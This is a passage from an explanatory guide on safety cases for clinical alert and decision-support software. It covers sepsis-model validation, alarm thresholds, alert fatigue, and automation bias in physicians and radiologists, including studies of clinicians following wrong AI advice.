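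The example counts the full cost of a false alarm even if staff ignore it. This overstates the cost if most of it comes from unnecessary treatment, but the high threshold still has the lower total cost if ignored false alarms cost nothing, at 2,567 against 3,194. A more important assumption is that staff ignore real and false alerts equally often. Experienced nurses may be better at telling them apart. If they ignored mostly false alarms and acted on 76 of the 80 hits, the low threshold would cost 2,190 and again be the better choice. The low threshold is better only if they act on at least 68 hits. The hospital therefore has to measure the share of real events that staff act on at each threshold, and the overall response rate is a poor substitute.

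Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed how to set alarms in factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms. They treated the alarm and the person as one detection system, in which each receives noisy evidence that partly overlaps with the other's. Designers usually chose the setting that gave the alarm itself the best detection and false-alarm rates. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best one for the alarm and person together, and that adjusting the alarm to the person's workload could bring large gains.

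A lower alarm threshold can work better, even though it causes more false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, read Sorkin and Woods as showing that a person with an alarm may outperform the person alone only when false alarms are fairly rare, but their own experiments favoured the lower threshold. Student pilots did a tracking task that stood in for flying while they watched a display for possible collisions, helped by an alert that was right in 75% of cases. The alert made ten misses and ten false alarms in one experiment, and four misses and 16 false alarms in the other. With the second alert, pilots complied less with the warnings, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the tracking task.

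The base rate probably explains the difference. More than half of the aircraft in those experiments were on course for a conflict, so even the alert with more false alarms was right 42 times out of 58. Pilots had good reason to keep checking it, much more than hospital staff who find that one alert in eight is correct.

A silent trial can't measure how staff respond to alerts, so a hospital has to show them real alerts to fill in the second table, preferably at more than one threshold. Until then, it could limit the number of alerts per shift and choose the lowest threshold that stays within the limit. In the example, a limit of 500 alerts would rule out the low threshold. The limit is also a value judgement and belongs in the safety case, because setting it means deciding how much staff time the alerts are worth.

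### The Epic Sepsis Model

No choice of threshold can make up for software that ranks patients badly. The standard measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

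*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study from Michigan, tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. With the alarm threshold set at a score of 6, the model gave alerts in 18% of hospitalisations and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its AUC was 0.63.

According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic replied that the researchers had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false positives. That is true, but a higher threshold could only have increased the number of missed cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's definition, which used only billing codes, was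 imprecise.

The Michigan figures also show why C_miss should include only preventable harm. About one in eight hospitalisations with alerts involved sepsis, but doctors were already treating most of those patients. The model flagged only 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics, and whose treatment an alert might therefore have changed. That is one for every 38 hospitalisations with alerts.

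Later studies of the first version found little better performance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model and 0.79 for the deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care. No tool scored above 0.79. Epic responded that most of the studies had tested first-generation models. That is a fair point, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025.

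The current version, released in 2022, is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Each system had first tuned the model to its own past patients. To compare the systems, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

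| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AUC** | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| **Score needed to catch 60%** | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| **Positive predictive value, by visit** | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| **Alerts per case within 12 hours** | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version beat the old one in all four systems, where the old one's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But a threshold that suits one hospital could be badly wrong for another. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and possibly far fewer. The table also shows that AUC is a poor guide to the burden on staff. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but only the third-highest positive predictive value, because sepsis was rarest there.

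The researchers' 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour with no blood count available, because the model is unreliable in those conditions. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases.

Dutta and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at another group of hospitals, where the AUC was 0.89. With a threshold score of 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, but it flagged 21% of all visits, and only 11% of the flagged visits involved sepsis. They found a net benefit only at low threshold probabilities, which means the alert is worth having only for a hospital that considers a miss many times worse than a false alarm. Many hospitals would say they do, and they should state that judgment in their safety cases.

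Hospitals also have to decide whether to count by patient or by alert. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues evaluated the current model both ways, without local tuning, in 31,951 hospitalisations (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). Counted by patient, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alarms for every correct one. It fell to 0.62, with 24 false alarms for every correct one, when they counted by individual prediction, which is closer to a nurse's experience. A hospital that considered a miss as bad as 20 false alarms would accept the alert on the first count and reject it on the second.

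Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for some hours to reduce the burden, as P-WIN does in Philadelphia. Wong and colleagues found that muting for eight hours cut the number of alerts substantially, though most of the remaining ones were still false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same delay, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than chance. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, which then mutes the correct alert that follows. A hospital that plans to mute repeats should therefore compare possible thresholds while muting is switched on.

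## What do too many alerts do to the people who receive them?

People who receive many alerts tend to act on a smaller share of them, so lowering the threshold for alerts can leave more patients without help. Alert fatigue is a lasting fall in appropriate responses caused by too many alerts, or too many useless ones. At least four different processes can lead someone to dismiss a correct alert, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

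| Process | What drives it | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned distrust** | Most past alerts were false | Fewer false alarms, or a quick way to check each one |
| **Habituation** | The same message keeps appearing, even if it is correct | Changing or retiring the message |
| **Overload** | Too many alerts arrive during demanding work | Fewer alerts of every kind |
| **Rarity** | Few of the cases people examine are real events | Practice cases that make real events seem less rare |

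### Distrust after false alarms

Psychologists call learned distrust the cry-wolf effect. In one of his experiments on it, Breznitz threatened volunteers with a shock and gave them three warnings over three minutes, during which they could act to protect themselves. He wanted to know how false alarms affected their fear and protective behaviour. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) lists his work among several studies in which repeated false alarms made people respond slowly or not at all.

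People can come to ignore most alarms when many of them are false. In one experiment, 56 students ordered supplies for a simulated chemical plant while an alarm warned of faulty containers. The share of alarms that were correct ranged from 10% to 90% across groups. Students whose alarms were correct 10% of the time ended up answering only about 16% of them. Of the 35 students whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them.

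Students won two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, so their best response to an alarm that was usually false was to ignore it and carry on with the orders. The stakes are different on a hospital ward. If missing a real problem is as bad as answering 50 false alarms, staff should answer an alert that is correct one time in 25, but a nurse who does so makes 24 wasted trips for each useful one. Her distrust of the alerts accurately reflects her experience, and a reminder to stay vigilant is unlikely to remove it.

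Letting people check alarms worked much better. In a second experiment, 80 students could look at the underlying data before deciding, which took about eight seconds. Even when only 10% of alarms were correct, they checked most of them and made the right decision on 98%. But where half the alarms or fewer were correct, the checking meant that students placed about a fifth fewer orders than in the first experiment. A longer check of about 14 seconds made little difference, but a further experiment found that the benefit depended on how much other work people had. The students worked in blocks of about 13 minutes, so it is hard to know how long people would keep checking this diligently on a ward.

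### Repetition and overload

Repetition alone can make people habituated to alerts, even without false alarms. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) followed 178 physicians who received alerts about a clinical trial that was recruiting patients. Responses declined steadily over 36 weeks, though physicians were still answering 30% to 40% of the alerts at the end. According to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*, referrals to the trial fell faster than responses did, so a hospital that counted only responses would have underestimated how much effect the alerts had lost.

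*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) looked for a similar decline among 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York and found none. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one for flu vaccination showed an early peak and then a drop, probably because patients seen later in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. This is weak evidence against habituation, because the typical clinician already received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year, which may have dulled their response to anything new before the study began.

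The same study found better evidence of overload. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder, so a clinician who would have accepted 20% of reminders would accept about 14%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, so clinicians seem to cope better with more patients than with more reminders per visit.

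These figures compare clinicians with one another, so they may partly reflect differences between their patients. Fatigue cannot easily explain why clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders, which suggests that such differences played a part. A randomised trial that Ancker and colleagues cite gives stronger evidence of causation. Baseman and colleagues sent public health messages by email, fax or text, and each extra message per week reduced recipients' odds of remembering the content by 41%.

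A new alert adds to the alerts staff already receive. In a 2023 hospital trial that used alerts to recruit patients with heart failure, physicians who received a trial alert also received a median of 28 unrelated alerts that day, according to *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care*. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 of those studies reported mainly negative effects. In some cases, hospitals deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because of earlier fatigue among nurses.

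### Missing rare events because they are rare

People miss more real events when those events are rare, even if they trust the system, have time and examine every case. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked participants to search displays for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

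Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to the daily work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in daily work were found by all six. The two settings differed in other ways, since the later session was obviously an experiment, but the radiologists were probably not less careful with patients they believed to be real.

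The effect can be much larger for the rarest targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

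Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. The usual explanation is that people come to demand stronger evidence before they report a target, and Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe this as a consistent finding. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, attribute the misses to hasty responses, which people can often correct if given the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed most of the effect to wandering attention in an experiment with 60 people. The cause matters for design because a confirmation step would help with haste, while shorter shifts might help with wandering attention.

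These studies involve searching pictures, but it seems reasonable to infer that their findings apply to alerts. At P-WIN's rate of one correct alert in 25, a nurse who answers ten a shift will see a correct one about every two and a half shifts. Caruso and colleagues also review evidence that the effect is stronger when people learn after each case whether they were right. Nurses on a ward get a lot of this feedback, since most alerts soon turn out to be false.

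Adding known targets, with feedback, can help people notice rare ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed 50 cases containing known targets into 250 ordinary ones, and people found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the added ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting such cases did no better than having two people screen every image. Using this method for alerts would also add to the workload that causes overload.

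### What override rates show

Most of the evidence on how clinicians treat alerts comes from software that checks prescriptions. This software usually applies fixed rules, such as a list of drugs that interact badly, but the clinician faces the same choice as with a machine-learning alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46% to 96%. An older review that Ancker and colleagues cite gives 49% to 96%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) calculates a pooled override rate of 80% for drug-interaction alerts alone.

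Many of these overrides are right. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Clinicians often explained that the patient had already tolerated the drug or that they would monitor the effects. If only 12% of a system's alerts are correct, a perfect clinician would override the other 88%.

Alerts with similar override rates can also differ greatly in how often the overrides are appropriate. In one outpatient study in the review, clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. A hospital looking only at override rates would have treated the two as equally troublesome and might have removed the kidney alerts instead of the allergy alerts.

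A high override rate doesn't prove fatigue either. The clinicians in that study overrode only 29% of alerts about duplicate drugs. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, argue that fatigue would be a more likely explanation if people dismissed every type of alert at a similar rate. If they dismiss one type much more often than others, they may be misjudging its importance, perhaps because the alert is poorly designed. In that case, making the alert clearer would help more than sending fewer alerts.

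Inappropriate overrides are still dangerous. Only five of the 23 studies looked at harm from drugs, but all five found more of it after such overrides. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports a similar problem outside prescribing. With AI as the first reader, the human second reader missed 45 cancers, including 13 that the AI had correctly flagged.

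### Measuring fatigue

Researchers have written about alert fatigue for years but agree little on how to detect it. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews that reported some measure of alerts or of responses to them. Only one gave an operational definition, a stated test for whether fatigue is present, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten reviews reported how often people overrode alerts, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

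Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall from baseline in the rate of appropriate responses, after allowing for other influences. A hospital would first decide what counts as an appropriate response to each alert, including when to dismiss it. It would then measure the baseline rate over an initial period and keep tracking the rate for long enough to rule out a busy week or a winter surge as the cause of any fall. Ray and colleagues present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

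The proposal improves on override rates because it separates good dismissals from bad ones. But combining them in one rate creates a difficulty when most alerts are false. Suppose a hospital reviews 200 alerts at launch and another 200 six months later, and 20 in each batch are correct:

| | At launch | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct alerts acted on** | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| **False alarms dismissed** | 160 of 180 | 172 of 180 |
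| **All appropriate responses** | 178 of 200 (89%) | 184 of 200 (92%) |
| **All overrides** | 162 of 200 (81%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |

Staff now dismiss four times as many correct alerts, yet the rate of appropriate responses has risen because they also dismiss more of the false ones. The hospital should therefore track responses to correct alerts separately. But if one alert in 25 is correct, the hospital needs about 500 alerts to collect 20 correct ones. Even a fall from 18 to 12 in the number of those that staff act on could be partly due to chance.

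A baseline can also mislead if staff are already overloaded when the new alert arrives. They may ignore it from the first day, so their response rate cannot fall much further. For example, clinicians in the study by Ancker and colleagues accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. A safety case therefore needs a minimum acceptable response rate as well as evidence that the rate isn't declining.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

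Removing low-value alerts has the most direct support, but the usual measure of success, the override rate, can mislead. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant drug alerts. The rate could fall that much without any change in the pharmacists' behaviour. If they override 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removes 500 that they always overrode, they will override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%. The hospital has still saved them 500 interruptions, which is worthwhile, but it hasn't shown that they pay more attention to the remaining alerts.

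Tailoring alerts to the patient is a more precise way to remove them. One of the most common reasons for an override is that the patient has tolerated the drug before, so software could check the record before warning about a drug the patient has taken safely for years. Repeated alerts are also good candidates for removal. They made up about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts that Ancker and colleagues studied, and after overriding a drug alert once, clinicians overrode later repeats 99.9% of the time. But when a condition changes by the hour, a repeat may carry new information, and muting sepsis alerts can silence the correct one. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that tailoring by severity or patient data was common, but only five of their 44 studies assessed patient outcomes.

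Severity tiers are meant to protect trust in the most important alerts. Suppose ten of 100 alerts are correct, and the software marks 20 as urgent, including eight of the correct ones. Then 40% of urgent alerts are correct. In an experiment by Getty and colleagues, described by Manzey and colleagues, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were correct, and slowly when 25% were. The lower tier would contain two correct alerts among 80, and staff may soon ignore it entirely. A safety case should allow for staff missing those two correct alerts.

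The reasoning for tiered alerts is stronger than the direct evidence. Fallon (2004), in *Combating Cry Wolf*, found that urgent-sounding spoken alarms reduced the cry-wolf effect, but this was a master's thesis. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that single-site studies found it feasible to use tiers, require justifications for overrides, and have software learn which alerts to suppress, but feasibility is weak evidence that these measures work. Requiring a justification also takes time and may produce only a habitual click. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that common reasons such as "Will monitor" are of little use for judging fatigue.

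Displays that don't interrupt take less of people's attention, but can easily be overlooked. One hospital system redesigned an advisory for the Storyboard, a summary panel in the patient's electronic chart. *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support* reports that the advisory then appeared 4.9 times per patient instead of 1.1, while clicks on its link stayed at 0.67 per patient. Clinicians were using the link as often as before for each patient, even though the drop in clicks per appearance, from about 60% to 14%, looks like severe fatigue. This kind of display suits a decision that can wait until someone opens the chart, but would be a poor choice for a child who may need resuscitation within the hour.

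Sending alerts to a dedicated responder makes sense, but there is little direct evidence for it. Hospital doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* linked fatigue to alerts that came at the wrong moment or didn't fit their role. A dedicated nurse would have fewer competing tasks and more time to check alerts. Students in experiments by Manzey and colleagues kept examining alarms under those conditions. But the nurse would also see every false alarm in the building, so both distrust and the effects of rarity might grow. A hospital that does this should rotate the role and measure how many correct alerts the responder dismisses.

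### What to claim in the safety case

A useful claim states a response rate and the alert load at which it holds. For example, a hospital might claim that no nurse on a unit receives more than 15 alerts per shift from all systems combined, and that at this load staff reach the bedside within ten minutes for at least 90% of correct alerts. The figures would have to come from the unit itself. The review that discusses severity tiers cites a survey in which British nurses reported being less vigilant when they received more than 20 alerts per shift than when they received fewer than ten, but self-reports from one survey cannot establish a safe limit for everyone.

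Any measure of alert load has to include alerts from older systems and cover the days with the most alerts. In the heart failure trial, physicians received a median of 28 unrelated alerts a day, but on a quarter of days they received 42 or more. A response rate measured on typical days is weak evidence of how physicians respond on those busier days. The hospital should also compare responses to its existing alerts before and after it introduces the new one, because a successful sepsis alert could draw attention away from drug warnings.

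Response rates are practical to measure. *Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Alert-Based Interventions in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2026) describes a trial in which patients' questionnaire answers generated 3,019 alerts. Staff contacted the patient in response to 85% of the alerts, and within 48 hours for 73%. Nearly half of the contacts required no intervention. A safety case would need the same kinds of figures, with correct alerts counted separately, and the number of alerts each staff member handled.

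A limit on alerts also needs a rule for any alert that would exceed it. If the software stops at 15 alerts, nobody is warned about the next patient, however high the risk. The hospital could send the extra alert to a colleague or let it replace a less urgent one. The hospital should also count any correct alert it holds back as a miss.

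## When do people follow wrong advice or trust a wrong silence?

Overloaded staff ignore correct alerts, but staff can also rely on software too much. They may act on a wrong recommendation, or overlook a real problem because the software gave no warning. Both are forms of automation bias. In a 1998 study of pilots in a simulated flight, which Alberdi and colleagues describe, Mosier and colleagues called acting on wrong advice an error of commission and overlooking a problem the software didn't flag an error of omission.

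A safety case needs separate evidence on when people follow wrong advice and when they trust a wrong silence. A wrong recommendation stays on the record, so someone can later compare it with what happened to the patient. After a wrong silence, there is no recommendation to review, and the person relying on the system may never learn that it missed something.

### Acting on wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice on physicians in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians were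 given unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in gave the first group an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Each wrong recommendation probably lowered scores by more than that, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

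But the first group had good advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap is help that the second group didn't get. The trial doesn't show whether the second group's physicians would have done better without AI.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), found a much larger gap. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

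| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, warns against applying these figures to real clinics. The AI was simulated, no patient's care depended on the answers, and its 30% error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists can be misled, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often this happens in practice.

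A better design records each person's answer before and after they see the advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* describes such a study of people who interpret X-rays. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, an AI would only have to be right more than about 26% of the time to improve average accuracy. For students, who gained 13.0 points from right advice and lost 9.6 from wrong advice, the threshold is about 42%.

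With the AI, the students' overall accuracy rose by 4.4 points, but their accuracy on images that showed disease fell by 3.4 points. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that the AI helped its students and missed that they had become worse at recognising disease.

### What happened in Kenyan clinics

Evidence from real patients is scarcer. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined records from 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. From July to September 2024, staff could press a button to get comments on their notes from GPT-4o, the model Qazi and colleagues also used. A panel of Kenyan physicians then compared the original notes, the AI's comments and the final notes for 1,469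 patient visits.

The panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits, or 7.8%, and rated 37 of them as major concerns and 78 as minor. The most common problem was an inappropriate drug. Clinicians appeared to carry the harmful advice into their final notes in 67 of the 115 visits, fully in 25 and partly in 42. In 118 visits, the AI's comments led clinicians to remove all or part of a risk in their original notes. Follow-up found no patient harmed by the AI's advice.

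Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. At least some of this difference is probably due to inertia rather than to harmful advice being more persuasive. When the researchers re-examined the major concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician "follows" that kind of advice by changing nothing, whereas beneficial advice usually requires a change, and clinicians made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of all visits.

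A clinician who asks for a second opinion and is told that a wrong prescription looks fine loses a chance to catch the mistake. A safety case should therefore count agreement with an existing error as wrong advice, even though the notes don't change.

The review also had no comparison group, and clinicians may have pressed the button mainly for difficult patients. The ratings depended on judgement, and one of the 30 evaluators raised ten of the 37 major concerns.

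### Is the problem the machine or the mistake?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to this line of research on the grounds that any inaccurate information harms reasoning, whatever its source. If so, a trial in which physicians do worse after wrong AI advice shows that they were misinformed, but not that they defer to machines in particular. To show such deference, researchers would have to give another group the same wrong advice from a person.

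In one experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The physicians' accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases, so the objection seems largely right about the psychology.

When the AI is wrong, a clinician may err out of awe of computers or out of ordinary trust in a plausible statement. The cause makes little difference to the main calculation in a safety case, because the clinician's error rate is the same either way.

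The reason people follow bad advice affects which remedy will work and what the AI should be compared with. If they follow it because it is plausible, a label reminding them that it came from a computer is unlikely to help much. A fair comparison has to include the wrong information that clinicians already get from colleagues, old notes and out-of-date guidelines. A hospital could argue that its AI is wrong less often than the tired registrar a junior doctor would otherwise phone.

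That argument is incomplete because software repeats its mistakes. The Kenyan system sometimes flagged a blood-oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A colleague who believed the same thing would affect only the patients they discussed, but software could mislead staff in all 16 clinics on the same day. The safety case should therefore cover how many patients a single error could reach as well as how often errors occur.

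### Trusting a wrong silence

Some reliance on silence is reasonable. In the earlier example of 100 children in intensive care, the software stays silent about 67, and one of them is heading for a crisis. The risk for these children is one in 67, compared with one in 20 for the whole group, so a nurse is right to worry less about them. But if she stops checking on them, probably nobody will notice the one who is getting worse.

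The classic evidence comes from breast screening. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 British readers the X-rays of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, along with a computer aid's marks. The researchers chose cases in which the aid had done badly. It had correctly marked only ten of the 30 cancers, had marked only the wrong places for 11, and had marked nothing for the other nine. Another 19 readers then judged the same X-rays without the aid.

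| Share of cancers recalled | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| **Correctly marked** | 81% | 90% |
| **Marked only in the wrong place** | 53% | 66% |
| **No marks** | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the aid and 54% without it.

Readers with the aid also recalled fewer of the cancers that it had marked correctly, where its output should have helped (top row of the table). That nine-point difference could be chance, but the researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, so the group with the aid may have been less inclined to recall anyone. This tendency could explain part of the 25-point gap for unmarked cancers, but subtracting nine points still leaves 16, which is a large effect.

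The readers also had good reason to trust the aid. All 20 had used it in an earlier trial, where between one in 12 and one in four of the unmarked cases had cancer. Nobody told them that the proportion was one in three in the new set, and few seem to have noticed. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five said the marks were more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study from this year in which ten readers judged 60 cases alone, then judged the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool.

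Their eye movements changed much less. Readers' gaze settled 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. This suggests they mostly still looked at the images but judged them differently. The result has a weakness similar to the 2004 study's, because readers with the AI also recalled fewer healthy women, even those whose images the AI had wrongly marked. Readers may have become less willing to recall anyone in the round with AI, which always came second.

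Alberdi and colleagues suggest several ways in which silence can mislead a reader:

- The reader searches an unmarked image less thoroughly.
- The reader notices something ambiguous, sees that the aid has not marked it, and takes this as reassurance.
- The reader lets an ambiguous feature pass at first, expecting the aid to mark it if it matters.

It is especially hard to prevent readers from relaxing before they see the aid's output. A reader could follow the official procedure exactly and never change a decision because of a missing mark, yet still recall fewer patients with cancer. The aid's label told users not to be dissuaded by an absence of marks, but Alberdi and colleagues point out that such a warning works only if readers know they are being dissuaded.

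An aid can also make a hospital's best staff less accurate. In the larger trial that preceded the 2004 study, the aid tended to help weaker readers detect easy cancers and to make the strongest readers worse at detecting difficult ones. It could do less harm to weaker readers on the difficult cancers because they would have missed those anyway.

### How much a silence can cost

The harm from relying on the software's silence depends heavily on how many real events it misses. Suppose 100 patients deteriorate, and nurses without software would notice 60 of them in time. A hospital is considering two alerts, one that warns about 40 of these patients and one that warns about 80. Staff act on nine in ten warnings.

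| | Weak alert | Strong alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients helped after a warning** | 36 of 40 | 72 of 80 |
| **Patients with no warning** | 60 | 20 |
| **Total helped if nurses still notice 60% of those** | 72 | 84 |
| **Total helped if nurses notice only 30% of those** | 54 | 78 |

If nurses rely on the weak alert's silence, the hospital is worse off than it was without software. The strong alert remains worthwhile even if nurses become much less watchful, because fewer crises go without an alert. These figures are invented, and patients the alert misses are probably harder for nurses to spot too, which would lower both totals. But a sensitivity of 40% is realistic, since the older rule-based tool in Philadelphia caught 39% of crises.

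Developers can lower the threshold so that the software misses less, but this usually adds marks. The eye-tracking study recommends that vendors prioritize reducing misses, since readers can often dismiss a false mark. It also advises against adding marks, because the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. Developers usually can't follow both recommendations without a better model.

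Large-scale use doesn't always show harm from wrong silences. Sánchez reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two people. If readers with AI support had trusted wrong silences much more often, more cancers would have been found between screening rounds. The rate of these cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A safety case for a similar programme could cite this result, but it would be weak evidence for an alert on a ward, where staff have many other duties and no fixed time when they must examine each patient.

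### Do skills fade?

People who rely on software for a long time may become worse at the task without it. The only direct clinical evidence Sánchez found is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, in a *Lancet* journal, of doctors who perform colonoscopies. AI tools highlight possible growths on the video during the examination. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one growth that can turn into bowel cancer.

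The researchers looked at 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres carried out without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of those afterwards.

This is an early warning more than proof of lost skill. The study was retrospective and compared two periods without randomisation, so the patients may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments did not capture. Three months is also a short time for a skill to decay, and too short to tell whether the decline would last. The doctors might instead have put less effort into examinations without AI once they were used to having it. A hospital would then need to change their habits rather than retrain them, but patients examined without AI would be no better off.

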